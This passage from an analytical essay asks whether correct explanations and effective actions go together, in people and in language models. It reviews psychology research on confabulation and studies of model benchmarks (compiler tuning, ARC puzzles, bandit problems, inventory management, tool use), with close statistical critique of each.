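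The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People may lower their rating for sewing machines because they have just failed to explain something else, not because they have found a gap in what they know about sewing machines. But they still have to fail at explaining something, which supports the view that explaining is difficult for them.

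The standard for an explanation can also be too high. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. If so, nearly everyone would fail a standard that required a complete explanation, including many people who can do the work.

### The reasons people give for their choices

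People are also often wrong about why they did something. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely explains their own behaviour but does not report its actual causes.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from their general beliefs about what causes what, so a shopper who knows that people choose stockings for their quality says that she did too.

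On this account, even a correct self-explanation may not come from introspection. Someone who correctly says that she slept badly because of the noise may be relying only on the general knowledge that noise usually keeps people awake, and a stranger could have given the same explanation.

The shoppers may have explained their choices more accurately than it seems. If a shopper compares the pairs from left to right and keeps the latest one unless it seems worse, she will end up choosing the rightmost pair while honestly judging quality at each step. Position then affects her choice only through the order in which she looks at the pairs.

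Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a more direct method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they secretly switched the photographs, handed the participant the face she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. Many participants didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In a later version with jam and tea, people detected no more than a third of the switches.

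According to the British Psychological Society, the reasons people gave for the switched faces did not differ from their reasons for real choices in emotion, detail or confidence, so a listener would have had no way to tell them apart. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many had cited but nobody had turned into a research programme.

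Choice blindness experiments show that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually false. A participant might correctly remember that she prefers a kind smile and be wrong only about which photograph she picked.

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue more broadly that psychologists have exaggerated the power of unconscious influences, partly because they measured awareness badly. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the evidence for these influences is only as good as the measures of awareness, but think that Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. They add that, given how the mind is organised, people will probably sometimes be unable to report what guides them.

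None of this directly refutes the claim that correct explanations and effective actions go together, because that claim is about explanations of phenomena. But it matters if a mechanic's explanation is supposed to show that the same understanding produced both her explanation and her repair, since she may have come up with the explanation afterwards.

### Taught subjects and practised skills

People are most likely to have both skill and a correct explanation in subjects that they learn largely through words and have to think about as they work, such as mechanics or programming. The learner uses the explanation to decide when a step applies, and a teacher can correct both the explanation and the answer. Skill without a correct explanation is most likely in catching a ball, controlling a complex system and using an inherited technique. In these tasks the learner gets her feedback from the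 results of her actions, which is enough to improve what she does without correcting what she believes about it.

Whether skill and correct explanation go together seems to depend less on the subject than on whether the learner needed the explanation to succeed. Geddes's participants could state the rule of a control task when they had looked for it, and Kim and Pak's students could practise a taught subject for years without mastering its concepts. A mechanic who tightens bolts by feel may never need to say how tight they should be, but she will struggle to trace an unfamiliar fault in a cooling system without some idea of how the system works.

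A teacher can therefore reasonably trust explanations when she examines a student on why engines overheat, but she has much less reason to expect that the student who explains best will also be best at fitting the new thermostat.

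## An experiment in which actions and explanations succeed at different rates

Chacón Sartori compared acting and explaining in language models, much as Berry and Broadbent had done with people running a sugar factory. He gave the models two technical tasks, made them state a hypothesis before every action, and recorded how often the action worked and how often the measurements matched the hypothesis. He chose tasks whose outcomes a machine can measure, such as whether a program runs faster, so that success didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

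### The loop and the two tasks

In both tasks, the model saw some measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change from a fixed list and saw the result, then repeated the cycle. It had to write its reasoning into a structured template, so every action came with an explanation. Chacón Sartori ran the experiments between late December 2025 and late January 2026, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check, but does not report its results separately.

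In the first task, the models tried to make ten small programs run faster. Seven do arithmetic with matrices and vectors, and the other three repeatedly update a grid of numbers. The models could choose from 12 hints that a programmer can give the compiler about how to translate a loop, a piece of code that repeats. Some hints were to unroll the loop, writing out several repetitions in a row so that the processor spends less time checking whether to repeat. Others were to vectorise the loop, so that the processor performs the same operation on several numbers at once.

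The models had to infer why a program was slow from three figures recorded by counters in the processor: how many instructions it completed per clock cycle, how often it failed to find data in its fastest memory, and how often it wrongly predicted which way the program would branch. Each program went through the loop ten times, with 20 repetitions of each configuration.

In the second task, the models adjusted the training of a small image classifier, a neural network with about 530,000 adjustable numbers that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. They could make 24 changes to the training settings, such as doubling the learning rate, which controls how much the network's numbers change at each step. The measurements were much more informative here. They included the network's error, or *loss*, on the training images and on a separate set of validation images, and the size of its gradients,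 which the training program uses to adjust each number. The loop ran for ten iterations. The classifier's accuracy started at 78.6%, and the best settings raised it to 82.4%.

### The two rates

The *action success rate* is the share of the model's interventions that improved the outcome, regardless of how the model explained them. Chacón Sartori's *abductive success rate* is the share of the model's hypotheses that matched the changes he then measured. For example, if the model predicts that a lower learning rate will make training more stable, and measured stability improves, the hypothesis counts as a match. He uses this rate to measure grounding.

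| Task | Actions that succeeded | Hypotheses that matched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler hints | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

With compiler hints, the models improved the programs much more often than they gave a matching account of what was slowing the programs down. With training settings, they usually described the problem correctly but often chose a change that didn't help. Chacón Sartori calls this pattern the Bidirectional Coherence Paradox because, in his view, the explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't tell from them which kind of failure to expect.

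He doesn't say how large an improvement had to be to count as a success. If any measured gain was enough, a hint that did nothing would seem to work about half the time, because running times vary a little by chance. The models' 72% would then be much less impressive than it looks. He also doesn't report a success rate for hints chosen at random, which would help settle this.

### A slightly faster program

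His main example from the compiler task is a program called jacobi-2d, which repeatedly replaces each point in a grid with the average of itself and its four neighbours. Claude proposed vectorising the loop to reduce cache misses, which occur when the data the processor needs isn't in its fastest memory and it has to wait. The program got faster, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18% in all ten iterations, so fewer cache misses can't have been the reason.

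Chacón Sartori suggests that the real cause was something the counters didn't record, such as the processor fetching data earlier or executing more instructions at once. He compares the result to what philosophers call epistemic luck, in which someone arrives at the truth by accident.

There may have been nothing to explain, because the best version was only 1.3% faster than the original. If the hints did nothing and random variation typically moved each measured speed by about 0.8%, we would expect the best of ten measurements to be about 1.3% above the average. Averaging over repetitions would reduce this variation, but he doesn't report how much remained. Clang, the compiler he used, also tries to vectorise suitable loops at the setting he chose even without a hint, so the hint may have changed very little.

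Larger gains are possible on programs of this kind. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) describes ComPilot, a system in which a language model also chooses changes to loops and learns from the results. Across the collection from which Chacón Sartori drew his ten programs, the best of five ComPilot runs made the programs 3.54 times as fast on average. The set-ups are too different to compare directly, but asking a model to explain a threefold gain would be a better test than asking it to explain a gain of 1.3%.

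### An unstable classifier

By the third iteration of the other task, the model had switched the classifier to stochastic gradient descent, a simple method for adjusting the network's numbers. Training became unstable, with gradients growing sharply and the loss varying more from one batch of images to the next. The model correctly identified the switch as the cause, then turned on *gradient clipping*, which scales any gradient larger than a set limit, here 1.0, down to that limit. The validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.17, 52% worse.

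This is a better example than jacobi-2d because the effect was large. It shows that a model can identify a problem correctly and still choose a bad remedy. The model could have switched to a different training method, which was also on its list.

But clipping is a standard response to large gradients, so it was a sensible choice given the diagnosis. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic that doesn't work has still acted on her diagnosis. A failed remedy therefore doesn't show that the model's explanation and action were unconnected.

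Chacón Sartori says that a doctor who can't treat a disease knows she can't and refers the patient to someone else, whereas a language model recommends every intervention with the same confidence. He reports no measurements of the models' confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities older models assigned to their own answers helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, so his claim needs testing.

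### Signals, priors and domain knowledge

Chacón Sartori explains the two results with a model he calls the Epistemic Triangle. It combines the rules of thumb that a language model learns in training (priors), its general knowledge of the subject, and the measurements it receives during the task (signals).

On this account, the tasks differ in *observability*, or how much the measurements reveal about the causes at work. The compiler counters reveal little, so the model relies mostly on prior rules of thumb. Its hints often work because those rules are sound, but the reasons it gives are often wrong because it can't see what the processor is doing.

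In the classifier task, the model can see fairly directly from the measurements what has gone wrong, so its diagnoses are usually right. The priors are less helpful for choosing a remedy, because training settings interact in complicated ways and practice varies. Better measurements therefore improve the explanations without necessarily improving the actions.

The part about compilers matches other researchers' complaints. *ECCO*, which presents another system for compiler tuning, says that approaches based on language models "often suffer from superficial pattern matching and causal opacity". To address this, it trains a model on examples that link features of the code to verifiable evidence about performance. If this works, the weakness may come partly from what models have learned about compilers, and not only from how little information the counters provide.

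Chacón Sartori derives three predictions from his account:

1. Tasks with intermediate observability, such as speeding up database queries, should produce a difference between the two rates that lies between +31 and −30 points.
2. Among tasks with low observability, those with weaker priors should show a smaller advantage for actions, because the model has fewer good rules of thumb.
3. Among tasks with high observability, those with simpler choices should show a smaller advantage for explanations, because it is easier to get from a diagnosis to a remedy.

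The prediction about intermediate tasks is easy to satisfy. An agent could succeed equally often at acting and explaining, or be 25 points better at either one, and still fit it. Testing the prediction also requires a way to rank tasks by observability before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a researcher could call a task "low observability" because the explanations failed.

The prediction about priors is more interesting. A researcher could invent compiler hints that are absent from every model's training data and compare them with familiar ones on the same programs. If the advantage for actions disappeared with the invented hints, that would be good evidence that learned rules of thumb had produced it. The prediction about simpler choices is sensible but does little to support the triangle, since on almost any account a model should choose better from a shorter list.

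### Other differences between the tasks

Chacón Sartori lists several differences between the two tasks besides observability. The models had 12 options in one and 24 in the other, their training text probably gave more consistent advice about compilers than about training settings, and training settings interact in more complicated ways. He accepts that he did not vary observability alone, so he cannot say that it caused the reversal.

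He does argue against the simplest alternative, which is that the classifier's problems are easier to diagnose but harder to fix. If the classifier task were harder overall, he says, both rates should have fallen, but the match rate rose. He says the objection "conflates absolute performance with the correlation structure". This doesn't answer the objection, because a task can be harder in one part and easier in another. Having twice as many options makes choosing a remedy harder, but it needn't make diagnosis harder. He also gives only one pair of rates for each task, so he has no correlation to cite.

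His suggestion for future work would be a much better test. Researchers could keep the same classifier task and add noise to the measurements given to the model. If he is right about observability, the match rate should fall more than the actions' success rate.

### How often both could have succeeded

The separate rates only set limits on how often a successful action came with a matching explanation. In 100 compiler cases with 72 successful actions and 41 matched hypotheses, both succeeded in at most 41 cases and at least 13, because 72 and 41 add up to 13 more than 100. The table shows these limits for both tasks, along with phi, which is positive when actions succeed more often in the cases that the agent explains correctly. Chacón Sartori does not give these figures, but they follow from his published rates.

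| Task | Both succeed | Only the action | Only the explanation | Neither | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, greatest overlap | 41 | 31 | 0 | 28 | 0.52 |
| Compiler, least overlap | 13 | 59 | 28 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Classifier, greatest overlap | 60 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Classifier, least overlap | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | −0.27 |

The published rates are compatible with both the greatest and the least possible overlap between successful compiler actions and matching hypotheses. With the greatest overlap, every action that came with a matching hypothesis succeeded, compared with 31 of the 59 others (53%), so a matching explanation would be useful evidence that the action would work. With the least overlap, only 13 of the 41 actions with a matching hypothesis succeeded (32%), while all the others did, so a matching explanation would be evidence that the action would fail.

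If the measures are sound, at least 31% of the compiler actions succeeded without a matching explanation, and at least 30% of the classifier actions failed despite having one. These mismatches are frequent enough that phi cannot have been close to 1 in either task. But success at acting and success at explaining could still covary, because covariation is a tendency that allows many exceptions.

In the classifier task, whether phi is positive or negative may depend on a single iteration. If his rates come from one run of ten iterations, six actions succeeded and nine hypotheses matched. Phi is then −0.27 if the action succeeded in the one iteration where the hypothesis didn't match, and 0.41 if it failed.

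His significance test hints at which it was. He used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores in two groups, and reports a value of 100 with *p* < 0.0001. If each group had ten scores, 100 is the highest possible value and means that every score in one group was higher than every score in the other. He doesn't say what the scores were. The ten compiler scores could be each program's difference between the two rates. The classifier task had only one network, so its ten scores may come from the ten iterations, each scored +1 if only the action succeeded, −1 if only the hypothesis matched, and 0 otherwise.

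On that reading, the unmatched hypothesis must have come with a failed action. If the action had succeeded, that iteration would have scored +1, and no compiler program could have scored higher. With the failed action, phi would be 0.41, so explanations and actions would have tended to succeed or fail together in the task he presents as a case of correct explanation without success. This is only a guess about how he scored the cases. If it is right, the test also has a problem, because it assumes that the scores are independent, and each iteration in a loop responds to the one before.

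Chacón Sartori says his code, experimental data and analysis scripts are publicly available. If the logs record both outcomes for each iteration, anyone could fill in the table above with the real counts and calculate phi separately for each program and each model.

### What counts as a match

Even the case-by-case counts would be hard to interpret because, as Chacón Sartori acknowledges, a matched measurement does not verify the proposed mechanism. A measurement may change in the predicted direction for some other reason, which gives a false match. A true hypothesis may also fail to match because its effect is too small or too slow to show up, or because no counter records it.

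He says that these problems affect the match rates more than the comparison between tasks, and estimates the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points. If that is right, the reversal still holds. Adding 15 points to the compiler match rate gives 56%, still below 72%, and subtracting 15 from the classifier's gives 75%, still above 60%.

But the errors probably don't affect the two tasks equally. He scored the compiler hypotheses using the same uninformative counters that the models were given. For example, a model might have explained that a hint worked because the processor fetched data earlier, which is one of the causes he suggests for jacobi-2d. None of the three counters records this directly, so the explanation could easily have gone unmatched even if it were true. Low observability makes it harder both for the model to find the right explanation and for the experimenter to recognise it. A fairer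 test would give the experimenter better instruments than the model, for example by running the programs on a simulated processor that records everything.

He may also have held the hypotheses to different standards. By his definition, a hypothesis matches only if it correctly predicts how the measurements will change after the intervention. The jacobi-2d hypothesis failed by that standard because the miss rate did not fall. In the clipping example, though, he counts the hypothesis as grounded because the gradients had grown after the earlier switch, and those measurements were already available to the model when it made its diagnosis. He does not say whether clipping then stabilised the gradients, as the model presumably predicted.

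If he scored other classifier hypotheses in the same way, the 90% partly measures how well models describe results they can already see, while the 41% measures how well they predict new ones. Prediction is harder, so the gap between the two match rates might be due as much to the scoring as to the tasks.

He assumed that the template guaranteed coherence and did not measure it. A template can make a model fill in boxes for its hypothesis and its action, but it cannot make the two fit together. The jacobi-2d explanation is a doubtful case, because vectorising a loop mainly changes how many numbers the processor handles at once, not how much data the program needs. An expert might therefore have noticed that the proposed action didn't suit the stated aim. To show that coherence hides the failures, researchers would need to have experts rate the explanations without knowing the results, then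 check whether the ratings differed between successes and failures.

### Longer histories and longer reasoning

In an appendix, Chacón Sartori reports varying how many earlier iterations the model could see in the compiler task. The average action success rate was highest, at 33.3%, with a history of five iterations, and was 20.0% with ten. Both figures are far below the 72% in his main results, and he does not explain why.

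The discrepancy matters because his argument depends on actions succeeding more often than explanations in this task. He gives no match rates for these runs. If the match rate was still 41%, explanations succeeded more often than actions, by 8 to 21 percentage points, and the compiler task would show the same pattern as the classifier task. The two sets of runs may have used different definitions of success or different programs, but a reader can't tell which figure better describes the models.

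He concludes from the appendix that language models are "one-shot reasoners" that do not learn from extended feedback. The results for individual programs give little support to this general conclusion. When the history grew from five iterations to ten, the success rate fell from 50% to 0% on the program heat-3d but rose from 0% to 40% on gemm. If each rate comes from about ten actions, these large, opposite changes could easily be due to chance.

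He also tested versions of both models that reason for longer before answering. The "paradox rate" fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs did not get faster. The standard model achieved the greatest speed-up, while Claude with extended thinking had the lowest paradox rate and the worst performance. He suggests that longer reasoning makes a model more consistent but less likely to act on an uncertain hypothesis.

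That is possible, but he doesn't define the paradox rate, and the definition makes a large difference. If it is the share of cases in which only the action or only the explanation succeeded, a paradox rate of 50% combined with the main compiler rates would give a phi of about 0.09, which is almost no connection. If it counts only successful actions with unmatched explanations, phi would be about −0.34. On either definition, a model can also lower its paradox rate by failing at both the action and the explanation, so a fall to 20% isn't necessarily an improvement.

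### Whether one counterexample is enough

Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks can't establish a general pattern, but says his argument doesn't need one. He says the assumption that coherence reliably signals grounding is a universal claim, so "a single counterexample refutes" it, and that two counterexamples pointing in opposite directions refute it decisively.

This would be right if relying on explanations required believing that every coherent one is correct, but it doesn't. A smoke alarm can reliably signal fire even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. "Reliably signals" is a statistical claim about how often two things occur together, and so is the claim that action and explanation *covary*. Refuting either claim requires knowing the frequencies among the cases that people actually judge.

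He could reply that his counterexample is a whole task, not a single explanation. If only 41% of the hypotheses about compilers were correct, then coherent explanations are not a reliable sign of correctness in every subject. This is a fair point against anyone who trusts a model's explanations regardless of subject, which is how he describes the assumption. But a more careful person might trust a model about car engines, where good explanations are common and repairs give clear results, and not about the inner workings of a processor. The study gives her no reason to stop trusting it about engines.

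In the classifier task, 90% of the model's explanations matched the measurements. If they were coherent, as he says, coherence and grounding nearly always went together, so the task isn't a counterexample to this assumption. It does count against the belief that a model with the right explanation will usually choose the right action.

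## Models that explain correctly and fail to apply what they explain

In Chacón Sartori's classifier task, a model often diagnosed a problem correctly and then chose a change that didn't help. Other researchers have studied many more cases, including poems, grid puzzles, games of chance and a simulated import business, to see whether models fail to use what they can state.

### Why one question can be enough for people

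A teacher can't check how a pupil would judge every poem, so she asks what a haiku is and takes a correct answer as a sign that he understands. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that such a short test can work because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and each misunderstanding affects both their definitions and their poems.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a person's understanding of a concept as a function, called an interpretation. For any relevant piece of text, such as a poem, the function returns 1 if the text counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation, given the interpretations people actually hold.

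Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as three lines of five, seven and five syllables; as three lines of five, eight and five; or as any poem with three lines. A single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is then a keystone. The poem counts as a haiku under both mistaken interpretations, so anyone who rejects it must hold the correct one.

A language model might interpret a concept in a way that no person does. For example, it might judge every poem correctly except haikus about trains, which it rejects as haikus. It would pass the keystone, a test designed for people, and still be wrong about haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages, and they call each case that the model gets wrong a *potemkin*. A test designed for people is therefore safe to use on models that misunderstand concepts in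 the same ways as people, but it may fail on models that misunderstand them differently.

Such tests can fail with people too. Kim and Pak's physics students had solved large numbers of textbook problems but still held common misconceptions, so those problems weren't a keystone for the concepts. The formal definition is also very strict. Under it, a poet who miscounts the syllables in one poem has the wrong interpretation of "haiku".

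### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to apply each concept in three ways: decide whether an example was genuine, write a new example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

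The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model's definition was correct, its average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. The classification figure is double the share of questions the models got wrong, which was about 27%. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than chance".

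In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme and, when asked about them, recognised that they didn't.

The averages combine very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to construct a game. A game task might require filling in a table of payoffs so that one player should choose the first move with a given probability, which takes algebra as well as an understanding of the concept.

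The researchers didn't measure how well people do on the same tasks. They say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and support this with selected examples. Their claim is plausible for rhymes but less so for biases. To test whether models could classify biases, the researchers used Reddit posts by people who wondered whether they were overreacting, and took the majority view of three psychologists as correct. If two psychologists saw a bias in a post and the third didn't, the researchers marked a model wrong for agreeing with the third.

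The study also doesn't show whether a correct definition makes correct use more likely, because only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few for a useful comparison. And a definition doesn't explain why something happens, so a model could define every concept perfectly without giving the kind of explanation that matters for understanding why.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the same understanding underlies what a model says and what it does. They asked models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own output in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, so it can't have been applying one mistaken idea consistently. But o3-mini, a model trained to reason in steps, did so in fewer than 2%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the gap between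 GPT-4o and o3-mini is a good reason not to assume that their successors fail at the same rate.

### Five uses of a puzzle's rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the same approach to newer models and to rules that a computer can check. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

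The researchers asked models to use each rule in five further ways, each in a fresh conversation:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule, with all five judgements correct;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

The researchers tested five models on 400 public puzzles, which some of the models had probably seen in training, and on 50 new puzzles they made by hand. The percentages below combine two runs.

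| Model | Usual test | All five uses | All five, if unrelated | Usual test, new puzzles | All five, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 2% |

A model's score on the usual test poorly predicts how often it passes all five uses. Gemini and Claude score almost the same on the usual test, but Gemini passes all five uses much more often. Kimi scores lowest on the usual test but does about as well as Claude on all five uses of the public puzzles.

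Some of the drop is expected, because even an agent that is good at each use will sometimes fail at one of the five. The table's middle column shows how often each model would pass all five if its successes were unrelated. Every model did better than that, so success at one use tended to go with success at the others. This positive covariation across cases may only mean that some puzzles are easier than others for all five uses.

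To separate inconsistency between uses from ordinary unreliability, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five uses. When they tried each of the five uses once, at least one failed in 25.5% of trials. When they tried a single use five times, at least one attempt failed in 20.2% of trials. So most of the failures would have appeared even if they had only repeated the same kind of question. Most of the extra failures came from the task of inventing a new pair. Without that task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

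### Contradicting one's own program

A program states a rule more exactly than a sentence does, and running it makes contradictions easy to find. Beger and colleagues ran the programs that worked on a puzzle's own examples and compared the results with the same model's other answers. On the public puzzles, when one of those other answers was wrong, it matched the program's result only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues conclude that models "frequently contradict" rules they have stated correctly.

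The 21.1% figure is less bad than it sounds. A wrong answer always contradicts a correct program, and it can agree with a program only if that program has a fault the puzzle's own examples didn't reveal. The figure therefore mostly reflects hidden faults in the programs.

A better measure, which can be calculated from the published counts, is how often a model contradicts its own program across all its answers, right or wrong. On the public puzzles, the models contradicted their programs in 3% to 17% of their judgements about pairs, depending on the model, and in 4% to 16% of the pairs they invented. On the new puzzles, they did so in 6% to 28% of their judgements. These rates are too high for anyone who needs to rely on the answers, but a model that has written a working program still usually judges new pairs in line with it.

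Like Mancoridis and colleagues, Beger and colleagues did not measure how often people succeed at all five uses. They showed each new puzzle to a few members of their team and kept it if at least one solved it in the usual way. They also ran most of the models with little time to reason. Without a reasoning budget, Claude's success at all five uses of the public puzzles fell from 38% to 22%.

### Calculating the best button

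Applying a puzzle's rule requires keeping track of a whole grid, whereas in a *bandit problem* an agent only has to choose which button to press. Each button pays out random amounts with a different average, and the agent tries to win as much as it can in a fixed number of presses. It has to decide how often to press the best button so far and how often to try others that might be better.

A standard method, upper confidence bound (UCB), assigns each button a score and selects the one with the highest. In its usual form, the score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times she has pressed that button. Suppose that after 22 presses, one button has paid an average of 0.5 over 20 presses and another has paid an average of 0.4 over two. Their scores are about 1.06 and 2.16, so she should press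 the second, because she knows so little about it.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. The model gave the right button the highest score in 87% of its calculations, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It more often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of cases in the paper's results, 64% in its introduction).

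Here the model had just worked out what to do, so it's hard to say it lacked the relevant knowledge. But the failure was narrower than "knowing without doing" suggests. When Schmied and colleagues had every button pressed once at the start, the largest version of Gemma 2 did almost as well as UCB. Its main weakness was avoiding untried buttons, rather than ignoring evidence when choosing. Training smaller versions on the rewards from the game also made them try more buttons. Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small model, and Schmied and colleagues say that larger models need study.

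### Running out of stock

Newer models show a gap between explanation and action in a more realistic task. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage the stock of an imaginary electronics importer for 26 weeks in 50 scenarios. Six hidden problems could arise, including port congestion, a failing supplier and a change in demand. Each week, the model received signs of possible trouble, such as long waits at the port, and had to place an order and write an explanation of what was happening. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took about three weeks, air freight cost $15, and every unit of unmet demand cost $20.

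To judge the results, they compared each model's costs with those of two automatic policies. One kept topping up the stock to a fixed level and ignored all signs of trouble. The other used Bayes' rule to estimate what was going wrong from the same signs that the model saw, then looked for the cheapest response. The skill score is

skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of model) / (cost of simple policy − cost of Bayesian policy).

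A model's skill is 0 if it does as well as the simple policy and 1 if it matches the Bayesian policy. In one scenario, the simple policy cost $9,101, the Bayesian policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Ran short in weeks it diagnosed | Ran short in weeks it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
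| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models detected problems about equally often, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a policy that did not detect problems at all. Correct diagnosis therefore did not predict which model would manage the stock well.

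The last two columns show that every model avoided shortages less often in the weeks when it named the problem, with phi between about −0.1 and −0.2 when calculated from these figures. Deb and Krishnan offer a sensible explanation, that severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to survive. Similarly, a doctor may lose more of the patients she diagnoses correctly, because the sickest patients have the clearest symptoms. Phi can therefore be negative even if the correct diagnosis helps, so anyone measuring covariation has to compare cases of similar difficulty.

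DeepSeek and Claude each identified a disruption correctly, but DeepSeek did too much in response and Claude did too little. DeepSeek recognised that a canal had closed, then bought so much protection that it was still paying for it after the canal reopened two weeks later. The model that clipped the gradients also chose a poor remedy after a correct diagnosis. Claude, in the scenario where its skill was 0.26, recognised that the port had become congested. It then declined to order by sea because 104 units were already in transit and more would "only add to an already oversized pipeline", even though its shelves were empty and many of those units were stuck behind the congestion.

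Claude's action followed from what it wrote, although Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct belief. If 104 units were about to arrive, ordering more would have been wasteful. Claude's mistake was failing to work out how the congestion it had identified would affect its own deliveries. On Woodward's account, understanding consists largely in being able to answer that sort of question. The example therefore looks more like a correct diagnosis made with too little understanding than a failure to act on understanding.

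As the paper acknowledges, the Bayesian policy also had the advantage of knowing the true chance that each problem would start or continue, while the models had only a description in words. Some of the difference in cost may come from the models' not knowing how long congestion usually lasts. Each model played each scenario only once, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

### All four combinations

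*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the joint figures that Chacón Sartori's study lacks, for 18 models on 1,076 tasks. In one condition, the researchers asked the model which tools, such as a weather service, a task required, without letting it do the task. In the other, the model did the task and they recorded which tools it used. Some tasks required tools, some required none, and the rest were a mixture.

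The table gives their rounded percentages for five models, with phi calculated from the unrounded figures. Where the same model has two versions, "thinking" uses extended reasoning and "instruct" does not.

| Tasks | Model | Both right | Only the judgement | Only the action | Neither | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools required | Qwen3-235B instruct | 53 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Tools required | Qwen3-235B thinking | 92 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.23 |
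| No tools required | Qwen3-235B instruct | 6 | 2 | 39 | 53 | 0.20 |
| No tools required | Qwen3-235B thinking | 5 | 20 | 14 | 62 | 0.02 |
| No tools required | Claude Sonnet 4.5 instruct | 6 | 23 | 15 | 56 | 0.00 |
| No tools required | Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinking | 3 | 42 | 8 | 47 | −0.14 |
| No tools required | GPT-5 | 55 | 39 | 3 | 3 | 0.01 |

When tasks required tools, reasoning almost closed Qwen's gap between identifying the right tools and using them. The instruct version correctly identified the tools it needed in 97% of these tasks but used the right ones in only 55%, while the thinking version used the right ones in 95%. The phi values for these tasks mean little because the models made so few wrong judgments that a handful of tasks determines the result.

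When tasks required no tools, reasoning improved the models' judgments but not their actions. With extended reasoning, the share of these tasks in which Claude correctly judged that it needed no tools rose from 29% to 45%, but the share in which it used none fell from 21% to 11%. Qwen showed the same pattern. On the mixed tasks, Li and colleagues found that reasoning models more often correctly identified which parts called for a tool, but still often used the wrong set of tools.

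GPT-5 is the clearest example of a model whose knowledge and actions are unconnected. It judged correctly in 94% of the tasks that required no tools and acted correctly in 59%, but it was hardly more likely to act correctly when it had judged correctly. Across all 18 models, the correlation between correct judgement and correct action (phi) on these tasks ranges from −0.23 to 0.28, with an average of about 0.05.

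This is the best direct evidence so far against covariation across cases, but it concerns a special kind of knowledge and a special kind of action. Judging that a translation needs no tool isn't explaining why anything happens, and a model that uses a tool it didn't need may still complete the task. Qwen3-Max solved 96% of the tasks that required no tools, although it used tools in most of them. Most of its "wrong" actions therefore achieved their aim. Checking an answer one already knows takes time and money, but it isn't always a mistake.

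### Competence and performance

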